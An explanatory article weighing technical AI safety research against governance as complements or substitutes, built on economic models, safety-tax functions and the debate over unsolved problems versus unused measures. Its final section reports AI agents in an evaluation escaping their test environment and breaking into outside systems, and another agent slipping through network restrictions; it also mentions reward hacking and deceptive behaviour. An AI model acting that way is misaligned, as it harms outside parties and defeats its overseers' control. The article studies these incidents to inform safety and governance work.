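# Technical AI Safety Research and AI Governance as Complements and Substitutes

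## What it means for safety research and governance to be complements or substitutes

Technical safety research and governance both aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe. Safety research looks for methods that make AI systems safe or show whether they are. Governance covers the laws, standards, international agreements and company commitments that shape what AI developers do, along with the advocacy and policy work behind them. The two affect each other. A law can give researchers time, a cheap safety method can make a law easier to pass, and success in one field can persuade people that the other matters less. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes additional units of the other worth more, and substitutes when it makes them worth less.

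*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five technical research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed machine learning systems. One is reward hacking, where a system that learns by maximising a score finds a way to get the score without doing the task. Another is side effects, where a system damages things that its objective leaves out. Technical safety research also includes work that detects danger without fixing it. *AI safety milestones*, a short forum post, gives two examples: a measure of how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and a tool for telling whether a model is trying to deceive its users.

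Governance includes norms and institutions from every part of society, not just government (Dafoe, *AI Governance*, 2022). One example is a frontier safety policy, a company's published plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These policies have since informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Another voluntary example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties. An agreement between the United States and China to pause development, with inspectors counting chips, would also be governance, but so far it is only a proposal.

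The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. If the tax is zero, nobody has a commercial reason to build the unsafe version. If a system can't be made safe without losing all of its performance, developers must choose between unsafe AI and no AI. Research can lower the tax, and governance can make developers build safe systems despite it.

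Much of the formal work on AI risk uses the hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a worked number: a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. (The formula is 1 − e^(−0.12). The result falls short of 12 percent because a catastrophe in March removes the possibility of a first one in June.)

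Developers are racing when they advance capability faster than they would if one common rule bound them all. One reason they race is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. A developer that speeds up puts everyone at risk but bears only part of the damage if things go wrong, so it goes faster than it would if it had to take all the damage into account. The other reason is rivalry itself. A reader of Dafoe's essay *AI governance* (2020) objected that competition often improves safety, since car buyers pay for it, and degrades safety only where third parties bear the harm. Dafoe replied beneath the essay that whatever one racer does to raise its chance of winning lowers everyone else's, so racers put too much into winning even when each risks only itself.

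Economic modelling can separate the two causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a common rule would stretch this to 69 months. If full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the prize for winning accounts for 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing. If full speed carries a 25 percent chance, the prize accounts for 44 percent. The externality accounts for the rest in each case. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and set how much the companies value the prize to match it, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

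### The cross effect

Let t stand for how far technical research has got and g for how good governance is, each between 0 and 1, and let P(t, g) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, or survival for short. Suppose research improves from t to t′. Work out how many points of survival that adds at the existing level of governance, g, then work it out again at a better level, g′. The cross effect is the difference:

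[P(t′, g′) − P(t, g′)] − [P(t′, g) − P(t, g)]

The cross effect is the amount by which better governance changes the gain from safety research. If it is positive, research and governance are complements. If it is negative, they are substitutes. The cross effect is the same when research and governance trade places, so governance cannot make research more valuable while research makes governance less valuable, at least for the same pair of changes on the same measure. For very small changes, the cross effect is the mixed second derivative ∂²P/∂t∂g, where P is the outcome measure, t is technical research and g is governance.

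Two simple cases give opposite signs. Suppose that survival requires both inputs: t is the probability that a working safety method exists, g is the probability that developers are made to use one, and the two are independent. Survival is then t × g. Now suppose instead that either input is enough, because a safe method protects the world whatever governments do and good governance protects it even without the method. Catastrophe then happens only if both fail, so survival is 1 − (1 − t)(1 − g). Raise t from 0.5 to 0.6 in each case:

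| | Governance at 0.5 | Governance at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival needs both | 25% to 30% (5 points) | 40% to 48% (8 points) |
| Either is enough | 75% to 80% (5 points) | 90% to 92% (2 points) |

The research is the same in all four cells of the table. When survival requires both safety research and governance, a new method helps only in futures where governance works, and raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 makes those futures more common. When either is enough, the method helps only in futures where governance fails, and the same increase makes those futures rarer.

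Two kinds of work can be complementary in the everyday sense and still be substitutes. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility (2026)* calls technical and governance work complementary because alignment work makes bad actions by AI systems rarer and less severe, while limits on what those systems can do keep local errors from becoming irreversible for civilisation. This division of labour is sensible, but if a catastrophe requires both a bad action and a failure of the limits, the two are substitutes (the table's bottom row), because better limits reduce the benefit of each further improvement in the model's behaviour.

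The sign also depends on the scale. When survival needs both, the research step multiplies survival by 1.2 whether governance stands at 0.5 or 0.8, so on a logarithmic scale of survival the inputs don't interact at all. When either is enough, the step cuts the risk by a fifth at both levels of governance, and the interaction vanishes on a logarithmic scale of risk. (Each case is neutral only on its own scale. There is no single logarithmic scale that makes both neutral.)

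Whether research and governance are complements or substitutes can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose the chance of survival is 20 percent with neither, 40 percent with research alone, 50 percent with governance alone and 80 percent with both. Research adds 20 percentage points without governance and 30 with it, so the two are complements when effects are measured in points. But research doubles the chance of survival without governance and multiplies it by only 1.6 with it, so they are substitutes when effects are measured as ratios.

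Whether two measures count as complements can also depend on whether their effect is measured by cumulative hazard or by the probability of survival. If each measure removes 0.3 from a cumulative hazard of 1, their effects on the hazard add up. But the probability of survival rises from 37 percent to 50 percent with one measure and to 67 percent with both. The second measure adds more than the first, so the two are complements on that scale.

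Medical researchers have had to choose a scale for the same reason. Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, note that differences in absolute risk suit decisions about how to allocate treatments, and that on this scale the interaction is the same whether one counts deaths or survivors. Similarly, someone choosing between grants wants to know how many percentage points each would add to the probability of survival. From here on, "complements" and "substitutes" therefore refer to effects measured in percentage points of the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

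Data from seven randomised trials of statins and blood pressure drugs, covering 27,020 people, show how hard it can be to tell whether two interventions are complements or substitutes. Of every 1,000 people who took neither drug, about 41 had a major cardiovascular event. One drug alone brought this down to 39, the other to 33, and both together to 27. The separate reductions sum to 10 and the joint reduction was 14, so the drugs looked like complements, but the confidence interval for the extra reduction included zero. Nobody can run such a trial on AI catastrophes, so evidence on whether safety research and governance are complements or substitutes has to come from models, narrower measurements and other fields.

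### How inputs combine and how people respond

The cross effect describes what given amounts of research and governance produce together. It does not include how people respond when either one improves, though discussions often treat the two as the same.

In the earlier case where survival needs both, with governance at 0.8, improving research from 0.5 to 0.6 should raise the chance of survival from 40 to 48 percent. If the improvement reassures legislators and governance slips to 0.7, the chance rises only to 42 percent. If a proven method instead encourages them to tighten the rules and governance rises to 0.9, it reaches 54 percent. In the case where either is enough, the same improvement in research lowers the chance of survival from 90 to 88 percent if governance slips to 0.7.

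Neither response follows from the cross effect. If research and governance are both necessary, a legislator who cared only about humanity's survival would strengthen governance when research improved, because each governance measure would then raise the chance of survival by more. But legislators also care about economic growth, foreign rivals and the next election, and they may be wrong about whether both are necessary. A company that counts only its own share of the hazard may respond to a safety improvement by developing AI faster. Game theorists use separate terms, strategic complements and strategic substitutes, for actions that encourage or discourage similar actions by others.

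How research and governance combine and how people respond to changes in either are separate questions that need different evidence. Suppose a new law led companies to cut their voluntary safety budgets. That would be crowding out, in which one party's effort leads another to do less. It would count against the law, but it would not show whether the remaining research had become more or less valuable. Similarly, a model in which research and governance multiply each other's effects does not show whether voters will lose interest in regulation once AI systems seem well behaved. Estimating the full effect of more research or governance requires answering both questions.

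### Dafoe's statement

Allan Dafoe wrote in a 2020 essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that work on AI safety and work on managing competition between developers are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. Dafoe founded GovAI and is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to his GovAI profile.

His example of substitution is that progress in managing competition can lower the burden on safety research, and vice versa. Developers who aren't racing have less reason to cut corners, so safety methods needn't be as good or as cheap, and a race does less harm if the methods are good and cheap. He also gave two examples of complements. A better understanding of the strategic risks from competition could help safety researchers choose what to work on, and technical advances in verification (checking what an AI developer or a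 rival state is doing) could make global coordination easier.

In both of Dafoe's examples of complements, unlike the cases in the table, one field supplies the other with something it uses. A verification method improves governance directly, but it is a complement because it also makes each additional diplomat or inspector more useful. Dafoe didn't estimate whether complementarity or substitution dominates, and he concluded that people should pursue every promising strand. Complementarity supports that advice, but substitution alone doesn't, since a funder might then do best to back whichever input is cheaper.

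Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an undated essay, is more quantitative. It argues that any solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. It measures technical progress by how efficient safe systems are compared with the best unsafe ones, a gap known as the safety tax. According to the essay, society has a good chance of coping with a 10 percent gap, through informal pressure among researchers or modest regulation, but is pretty unlikely to cope with a tenfold one. At today's growth rates, a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the relative influence of whoever used unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, so even a small amount of cheating would soon matter. Raising safe systems from 10 percent of full efficiency to 90 percent is therefore worth more than raising them from 1 percent to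 10.

These are one author's judgements, with no data behind them. If they are roughly right, though, the same improvement in governance would complement early safety research and substitute for later safety research. Governments strong enough to hold back a tenfold advantage would make the step from 1 percent to 10 percent very valuable and the step from 10 percent to 90 percent much less valuable.

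Technical safety research acts on governance through several channels:

- Cheaper safe methods lower the safety tax, so a rule that requires them costs developers less and meets less resistance.
- Tests give rules something to refer to. *Position (2024)*, a paper on the technical needs of AI governance, includes among the questions that need further research which systems count as high-risk, what developers should disclose and whether they comply.
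- Verification lets rivals trust an agreement for longer. In a worked example by Gan, two countries can sustain a pause for about 19 months, and for about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.
- Research that exposes dangerous behaviour can create demand for rules.
- Systems that seem safe can weaken that demand, or encourage developers to speed up.

Governance acts on research in turn:

- A slower pace of development gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous systems arrive.
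- Rules can oblige developers to use methods that already exist, without which finished research may sit on the shelf.
- Legal duties and public money can bring more people into safety work, or pull them into compliance tasks that do little for safety.

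## Models that treat research and governance as two inputs to safety

The previous section compared two cases, one where survival needs both research and governance and one where either is enough. Economists have studied a wider range of cases, mostly in work on public goods and factories. Their models differ in how easily one input can replace the other, and therefore in how much it matters if one lags behind.

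T is the level of technical research, G is the level of governance, and S is the resulting level of safety, each between 0 and 1. We can compare the models using T = 0.8 and G = 0.2, which represent a world with good methods and weak rules. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

### The weakest link

If neither input can substitute for the other at all, safety equals the smaller of the two: S = min(T, G). The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall whose strength depends on its height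 at the lowest point.

Suppose inspectors for an AI treaty have the technology to monitor 80 percent of the world's AI chips, but governments have agreed to open only 20 percent to inspection. The treaty covers 20 percent, and better monitoring technology adds nothing until governments open more chips to inspection. If they opened all of them, coverage would stop at 80 percent, and only better technology could raise it.

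In this model, extra money improves safety only if it goes to the neglected input. Few real cases fit the model exactly. Better monitoring technology would probably also make inspections cheaper or more reliable at the sites already open, so it would help somewhat even with only 20 percent of sites open.

### The multiplied chain

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production with cases like this in mind. Making a product takes n tasks, and each worker has a skill q, the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, so small differences in skill compound. Ten workers with a q of 0.95 preserve 60 percent of the value, while ten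 with 0.90 preserve only 35 percent.

Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Each worker's skill is then worth more when the other workers are skilled, which is the positive cross effect that defines complements.

Turning a safety idea into a safe system takes a similar series of steps. Researchers have to find a method, testers have to confirm that it works on the newest model, developers have to apply it, and someone has to catch those that don't. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, all four succeed 41 percent of the time. Perfecting any single step raises that to only 51 percent.

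With just two steps, S = T × G, the earlier case where survival needs both. Safety in the running example is 0.16. Raising governance from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.08, and raising research from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.02. The same increase adds four times as much safety when it goes to the neglected input, but improving the stronger input still helps, unlike in the weakest-link model. If governance is zero, research does not increase safety.

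*When causes multiply*, a forum post about charitable priorities, uses a similar model. For example, it says that technical ideas for better decisions, such as forecasting methods, multiply with the willingness of institutions to use them. A commenter replied that diminishing returns matter far more than multiplication, because few donors can change either input by much. The arithmetic partly supports the commenter. A funder who raises T and G by 1 percent each raises their product by 2.01 percent, and only 0.01 percentage points of that come from the interaction between the two grants. But the value of a unit of research still depends on how much governance everyone else has already produced, and that effect can be large even for a small funder.

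### Partial replacement

Often one input can do part of the other's work. A developer can sometimes run a badly behaved model safely under tight restrictions, and a better behaved one under looser restrictions. Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with the constant-elasticity function:

S = [a T^r + (1 − a) G^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on research, between 0 and 1, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). With an elasticity of 2, if research becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to governance, a planner who wants the same safety at the lowest cost will raise the ratio of governance to research by 2 percent.

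Changing r turns the function into several familiar ones:

- As r falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity approaches 0 and S approaches min(T, G), the weakest link.
- As r approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and S approaches T^a × G^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. With equal weights, the two-step chain is its square.
- At r = 1, the elasticity is infinite and S is a weighted average, so a unit of one input always replaces a fixed amount of the other.
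- As r rises above 1 without limit, S approaches max(T, G), which Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule. (The expression 1/(1 − r) is negative in this range and no longer measures ease of replacement.)

Cornes and Hartley (2006) used a generalised version of this function to study contributions to public goods. Hirshleifer's two rules are the extremes, and Cornes and Hartley (2007) call the milder cases "weaker link" and "better shot".

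With equal weights, the running example gives these results:

| Elasticity | Safety at T = 0.8, G = 0.2 | Gain from raising G to 0.3 | Gain from raising T to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest link) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Infinite (average) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The harder it is to replace one input with the other, the greater the advantage of improving the neglected one. The ease of replacement, called the elasticity of substitution, also determines how a funder should split a budget between the two, which a later section discusses.

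There is a trap in the vocabulary here. Economists often call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, but the cross effect can still be positive. For this function it is

∂²S/∂T∂G = a(1 − a)(1 − r)(TG)^(r−1) S^(1−2r)

which is positive whenever r is below 1. At an elasticity of 2, for example, raising G from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the gain from the research step from 0.037 to 0.040. By the definition used here the two are still complements, though only weakly.

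That conclusion holds if S is itself the probability of avoiding catastrophe. If the probability has diminishing returns to safety, research and governance must be less substitutable to count as complements. If it is the square root of S, for example, they are complements only when the elasticity is below 2. So even a good estimate of r wouldn't by itself show whether they are complements. Such an estimate is a long way off because, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

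### Redundancy

When either input is enough and they fail independently, S = 1 − (1 − T)(1 − G). Safety in the running example is 0.84. Raising research from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.08 and raising governance from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.02, exactly the reverse of the multiplied chain. An extra unit of the neglected input is now worth less than an extra unit of the strong one, so neglect by itself is no reason to spend more on it. (It may still be cheaper to improve, which is a separate argument.)

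Kremer also mentions this case, with the example of a second pilot who takes over if the first fails, and notes that it reverses the best way to form teams. Suppose four pilots, two of them 90 percent reliable and two 50 percent reliable, are assigned in pairs to two planes. If either pilot can land the plane, pairing strong with weak gives an expected 1.90 safe flights, against 1.74 from pairing like with like. If landing takes both pilots, pairing like with like is better, by 1.06 to 0.90. By the same reasoning, the best safety researchers do the most good at companies under strict rules if safety needs both inputs, and at companies under weak rules if either input is enough.

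Whether governance is a backup to technical research depends on the kind of governance. A rule that requires developers to use a safety method is useless if no method exists, so a model should multiply its contribution by that of research. An enforceable ban on building dangerous systems can be a backup because it works without any method for making them safe, though detecting violations still takes some technical work.

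The benefit of combining protections also depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single protection that fails 1 percent of the time with ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, which is worse than the single protection.

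Research and governance could easily share a cause of failure. If each fails 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. But if half of each one's failures come from a sudden jump in capability, too fast for either researchers or legislators to keep up with, both fail 5.3 percent of the time.

Dung and Mai also checked seven alignment techniques (ways of making AI systems behave as intended) against seven conditions that could defeat them. The techniques that cost developers little, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, share almost all of their weaknesses. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AI systems. Both carry a high safety tax,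 and one of the seven conditions is that the developer is unwilling or unable to pay it. Dung and Mai conclude that political action to make developers more willing to pay is crucial. On this account, techniques can back each other up and so act as substitutes, but the expensive ones still need governance before anyone will use them. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory.

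### A threshold model

The following model is the author's own working and comes from no published source. A developer acts safely when its willingness to pay for safety, w, exceeds the safety tax, τ. Research lowers τ and governance raises w. Nobody knows either figure exactly, so suppose that uncertainty about the gap w − τ follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with standard deviation s. Call the probability that the developer acts safely P. Then

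P = Φ((w − τ)/s)

where w and τ now stand for the best guesses and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

For example, suppose the best guess is that a developer would accept a 10 percent loss of performance, that safe methods cause a 30 percent loss, and that s is 10 percentage points. The tax then exceeds the developer's willingness by two standard deviations, and P is 2.3 percent. If one unit of progress is 10 percentage points, a unit of research cuts the tax to 20 percent, and a unit of governance raises willingness to 20 percent.

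| Starting point | After one unit of either | After one unit of both |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

In the top row, one unit of research raises the probability that the developer acts safely by 13.6 percentage points without the unit of governance and by 34.1 points with it, so the two are complements. In the bottom row, these figures are reversed, so they are substitutes. In the middle row, research adds the same amount either way. For very small steps, research and governance are complements when the developer is less likely than not to act safely, and substitutes when it is more likely. For larger steps, they are complements if one step alone would leave that probability below 50 percent, and substitutes if it would leave it above 50 percent.

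The reason is the shape of the bell curve. Each unit of progress shifts the curve by the same distance, and the gain is the area under the curve that crosses the threshold. That area is small in the tail and largest near the middle, so the first units add little themselves but increase the gain from later units by moving the middle of the curve closer to the threshold.

In this model, research and governance are perfectly interchangeable in closing the gap, since cutting the tax by one point has the same effect as raising willingness by one point. They are still complements when the chance of success is low. But because they are interchangeable, a neglected input gets no special priority, and a funder should buy whichever closes the gap more cheaply.

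Two people could accept the same model and still disagree about whether research and governance are complements or substitutes. Someone who thinks developers will probably act recklessly should see them as complements, and someone who thinks developers will probably behave well should see them as substitutes.

The switch comes at 50 percent because the bell curve peaks there. With a lopsided distribution, it would come at that distribution's peak, which may not be at 50 percent. The switch also comes later when there are several developers and a lapse by any one of them is enough for a catastrophe. With three developers whose chances of acting safely are equal and independent, research and governance remain complements until each developer is about 78 percent likely to act safely. With ten developers, the figure is 92 percent.

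Finally, the model assumes that a safe method exists at some price. If the method might not work at all, P must be multiplied by the chance that it does, and raising that chance complements everything that makes developers willing to pay. The next section discusses whether the main constraint is finding a method that works or getting developers to pay for it.

### Inputs with several parts

These models all treat research and governance as single quantities, but each covers several kinds of work. People have made this point about research in forum discussions of AI safety. Debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and amplification are alternative ways of supervising systems that people can't easily check, so it may not matter if one of them is neglected. The effects of getting a model to have the right aims and getting it to behave reliably in unfamiliar situations probably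 multiply, because both problems have to be solved. A large total budget for safety research is therefore a poor measure of progress if one of these two problems gets almost none of it.

Splitting the inputs can also change whether research and governance are complements or substitutes. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an essay on how to solve the alignment problem, distinguishes three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when necessary. Safety progress is mostly technical, capability restraint is mostly governance, and risk evaluation depends heavily on technical tests.

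The essay's factors suggest a simple combination. Suppose the world survives either if safety progress succeeds, or if risk evaluation spots the danger and restraint then stops it. Put each factor at 0.5 and treat them as independent, so that survival is 62.5 percent. These are invented numbers, but they show what happens when restraint improves from 0.5 to 0.8:

| Research step | Gain with restraint at 0.5 | Gain with restraint at 0.8 |
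|---|---|---|
| Safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 | 7.5 points | 6 points |
| Risk evaluation from 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.5 points | 4 points |

Better governance makes safety methods less valuable and danger tests more valuable, so whether technical research complements governance depends on the kind of research. An average over the two kinds would hide this difference.

Governance has parts too, because it has to reach many developers. A safety method that one laboratory publishes is available to all of them, which is close to the best-shot rule. Hirshleifer associated that rule with cases where a single prize is overwhelmingly important and anyone's effort might secure it. Restraint is closer to a weakest link if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Varian shows that when effort is harder for some people than for others, adding more people makes a system more reliable if efforts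 add up and less reliable if the outcome depends on whoever makes the least effort. More AI developers could therefore improve safety methods while weakening restraint.

### Behaviour that the models leave out

The models so far take the levels of research and governance as given. Public-goods theory also covers how contributors respond to each other, which depends on how their contributions combine. In Varian's weakest-link model, each person matches the other's effort up to a personal maximum. Any common level from zero to the lower of the two maximums is stable, so both can get stuck doing very little. If one visibly moves first, they end up at the highest stable level, because the first mover knows the other will follow. In the best-shot model, one person does all the work and the other free-rides.

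Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments where participants moved in turn. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

These results carry over to AI only loosely, since legislators have goals besides safety. But if they believe that any one good safety method will be enough, they have a reason to leave the problem to the laboratories.

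In every model above, more research never reduces safety. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post, argues that it can. Without regulation, cautious laboratories adopt the standards that safety research produces and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. The post concludes that the leading laboratory is typically more reckless when research is strong and governance is weak than under any other combination of the two.

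This argument depends on safe methods slowing down the laboratories that use them. Some research does produce standards that slow laboratories down, such as long test programmes before release. But research that lowers the safety tax has the opposite effect, since a cautious laboratory then gives up less speed. Some methods even benefit the laboratories that use them. Dung and Mai note that training on human ratings makes models more useful as well as better behaved. The post is most convincing about research that adds burdensome precautions which only some developers will take. In that case, a rule binding all developers would remove the problem.

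## Whether the limit is unsolved problems or unwillingness to use known measures

The threshold model above leaves open whether a safe method exists at all, and people who worry about AI disagree on this. Some think that nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. Others think that companies know enough to avoid most of the danger but don't act on what they know. The disagreement matters for governance because a rule requiring developers to use safety methods is useless if none exist, but could remove most of the danger if good methods are going unused.

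### Safety tax functions

Some people speak of solving the alignment problem, after which spending on safety could stop. Others speak of a safety tax, which suggests devoting a constant share of resources to safety forever. *Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) reconciles the two by letting the required tax change as the technology becomes more capable.

Each level of capability requires some amount of safety work to avert the danger. Cotton-Barratt measures both capability and safety by the total investment needed to reach them, in a shared unit such as dollars or researcher-months. The required safety tax is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment.

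Some problems only need to be solved once. Fire-resistant materials stop buildings from burning down, and they work in buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. Others, like computer security, need ongoing work because advances in computing keep creating new ways to attack computers. Many problems have both features. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every transmission slightly less efficient.

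The table below uses invented figures. The once-and-done problem requires $50 billion of safety research by the time capability spending reaches $100 billion. The mixed problem requires the same research plus 1 percent of all capability spending. In the ongoing problem, the tax doubles whenever capability spending grows tenfold.

| Capability spending so far | Once-and-done | Mixed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
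| $10 billion | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 50% | 51% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 6% | 40% |
| $10 trillion | 0.5% | 1.5% | 80% |

If developers will pay up to 30 percent, then with the once-and-done problem they would pay less than is needed only around the peak, and a temporary agreement covering the peak would be enough. With the ongoing problem, they would pay less than is needed from somewhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion onward, so the agreement would have to be permanent.

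Cotton-Barratt thinks the safety tax typically peaks partway through a technology's development. Weak technologies need little safety work, and at technological maturity there is nothing left to discover, so only the cost of applying known methods remains. In between, developers must also pay for research. He guesses that the difficulty of coordinating depends most on the peak's height, then on how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax stays afterwards. A peak of 0.1 percent would be fairly easy to deal with, while one at 1,000 times capability spending would take very serious coordination. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

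Research lowers the curve in two ways. Whoever reaches the next level of capability doesn't have to pay to develop a method that academics have already published, and a cheaper method also lowers the long-run cost. If a problem is unsolved at some level of capability, no amount of spending on existing methods makes a system at that level safe, and the required tax is in effect infinite. Money can pay for more research, but research takes time, and Cotton-Barratt notes that some of it may not be able to start until systems reach a certain level. So a rich company could be unable to solve a problem in six months that it could solve in ten years.

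### Unsolved, unpaid or unknown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, is the best-known proponent of the view that the core problem is unsolved. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that building superhuman AI with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. They argue that developers train modern systems without designing their inner workings, so they can't choose which goals a system ends up with. Developers also couldn't learn from their mistakes with a system that could overpower them. On this view, no amount of spending on known safety measures would be enough at that level of capability, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt.

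OpenAI has taken a milder position. In a passage in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This leaves open the possibility that existing methods would be good enough at a slower pace.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts more weight on unwillingness. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he said that companies had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with appropriate safety measures, and now planned to release them even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His complaint assumes that someone can demonstrate the danger before release, which not everyone accepts.

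Competition can lead companies to skip safety measures they could afford. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model that its author developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. In the model, each developer splits its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how it fares against rivals.

A simpler invented example shows the problem. Two companies share a market worth 100. A company that builds a safe system loses 10 of its half to a rival that doesn't. Each unsafe system adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 100. If both build safely, each gets 50. If one switches to an unsafe system, it gets 60 minus an expected loss of 5, which is 55. The other now gets 40 minus 5, or 35, so it does better by switching too, and both end up with 40. Both companies know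 how to build safely and would prefer that both did, but neither has a reason to do it alone. (The example ignores the harm to everybody else, which would make the outcome worse.)

It's also possible that nobody yet knows whether existing measures are enough. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each tolerable level of risk. When engineers understand a problem well, the curves lie close together, because extra safety mostly comes from adding redundancy. When people have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI, the curves are far apart. Cutting the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent could then take many times the spending, because the money has to cover the possibility that the problem is very hard. The curves move closer together if experience shows whether the measures worked.

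Two leading developers seemed to disagree about this in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so neither was impartial.

One way to sort real cases is by what a developer did after something went wrong. If it fixed the problem in weeks with tools it already had, it could have used them earlier but hadn't. If it had no fix and had to withhold the system, the problem was unsolved, at least for that company at that time. This test is rough, since a company may also withhold a product because the fix is expensive.

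### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved more than 1,000 agents, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, also lists encryption of unfinished models, monitoring of everything agents do and write during internal use, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

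This looks mostly like neglect. Isolation, network controls and monitoring are ordinary parts of computer security, and OpenAI added much of what was missing within two months. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

But containment was needed only because the agents tried to do something their developer didn't want. OpenAI couldn't train that tendency away in two weeks, and nobody else has shown how to remove it reliably. Better containment would have prevented the break-in but left the tendency in place.

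The fix also didn't last. In September another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This fits Cotton-Barratt's idea of an ongoing problem, with each generation of agents finding gaps that the previous one missed, but OpenAI could equally have been careless again.

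OpenAI admitted to several similar events. Its agents also broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and targeted the websites of two US government agencies, Engadget reported. The causes might differ, but together the cases suggest that sealing off test environments had not been a priority, because routine checks should have caught some of these problems sooner.

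A less dramatic case from the same month does not clearly show whether the limit was unsolved problems or unwillingness to use known measures. OpenAI staff had limited access to a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI had found that models forgot instructions during long tasks. After it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.

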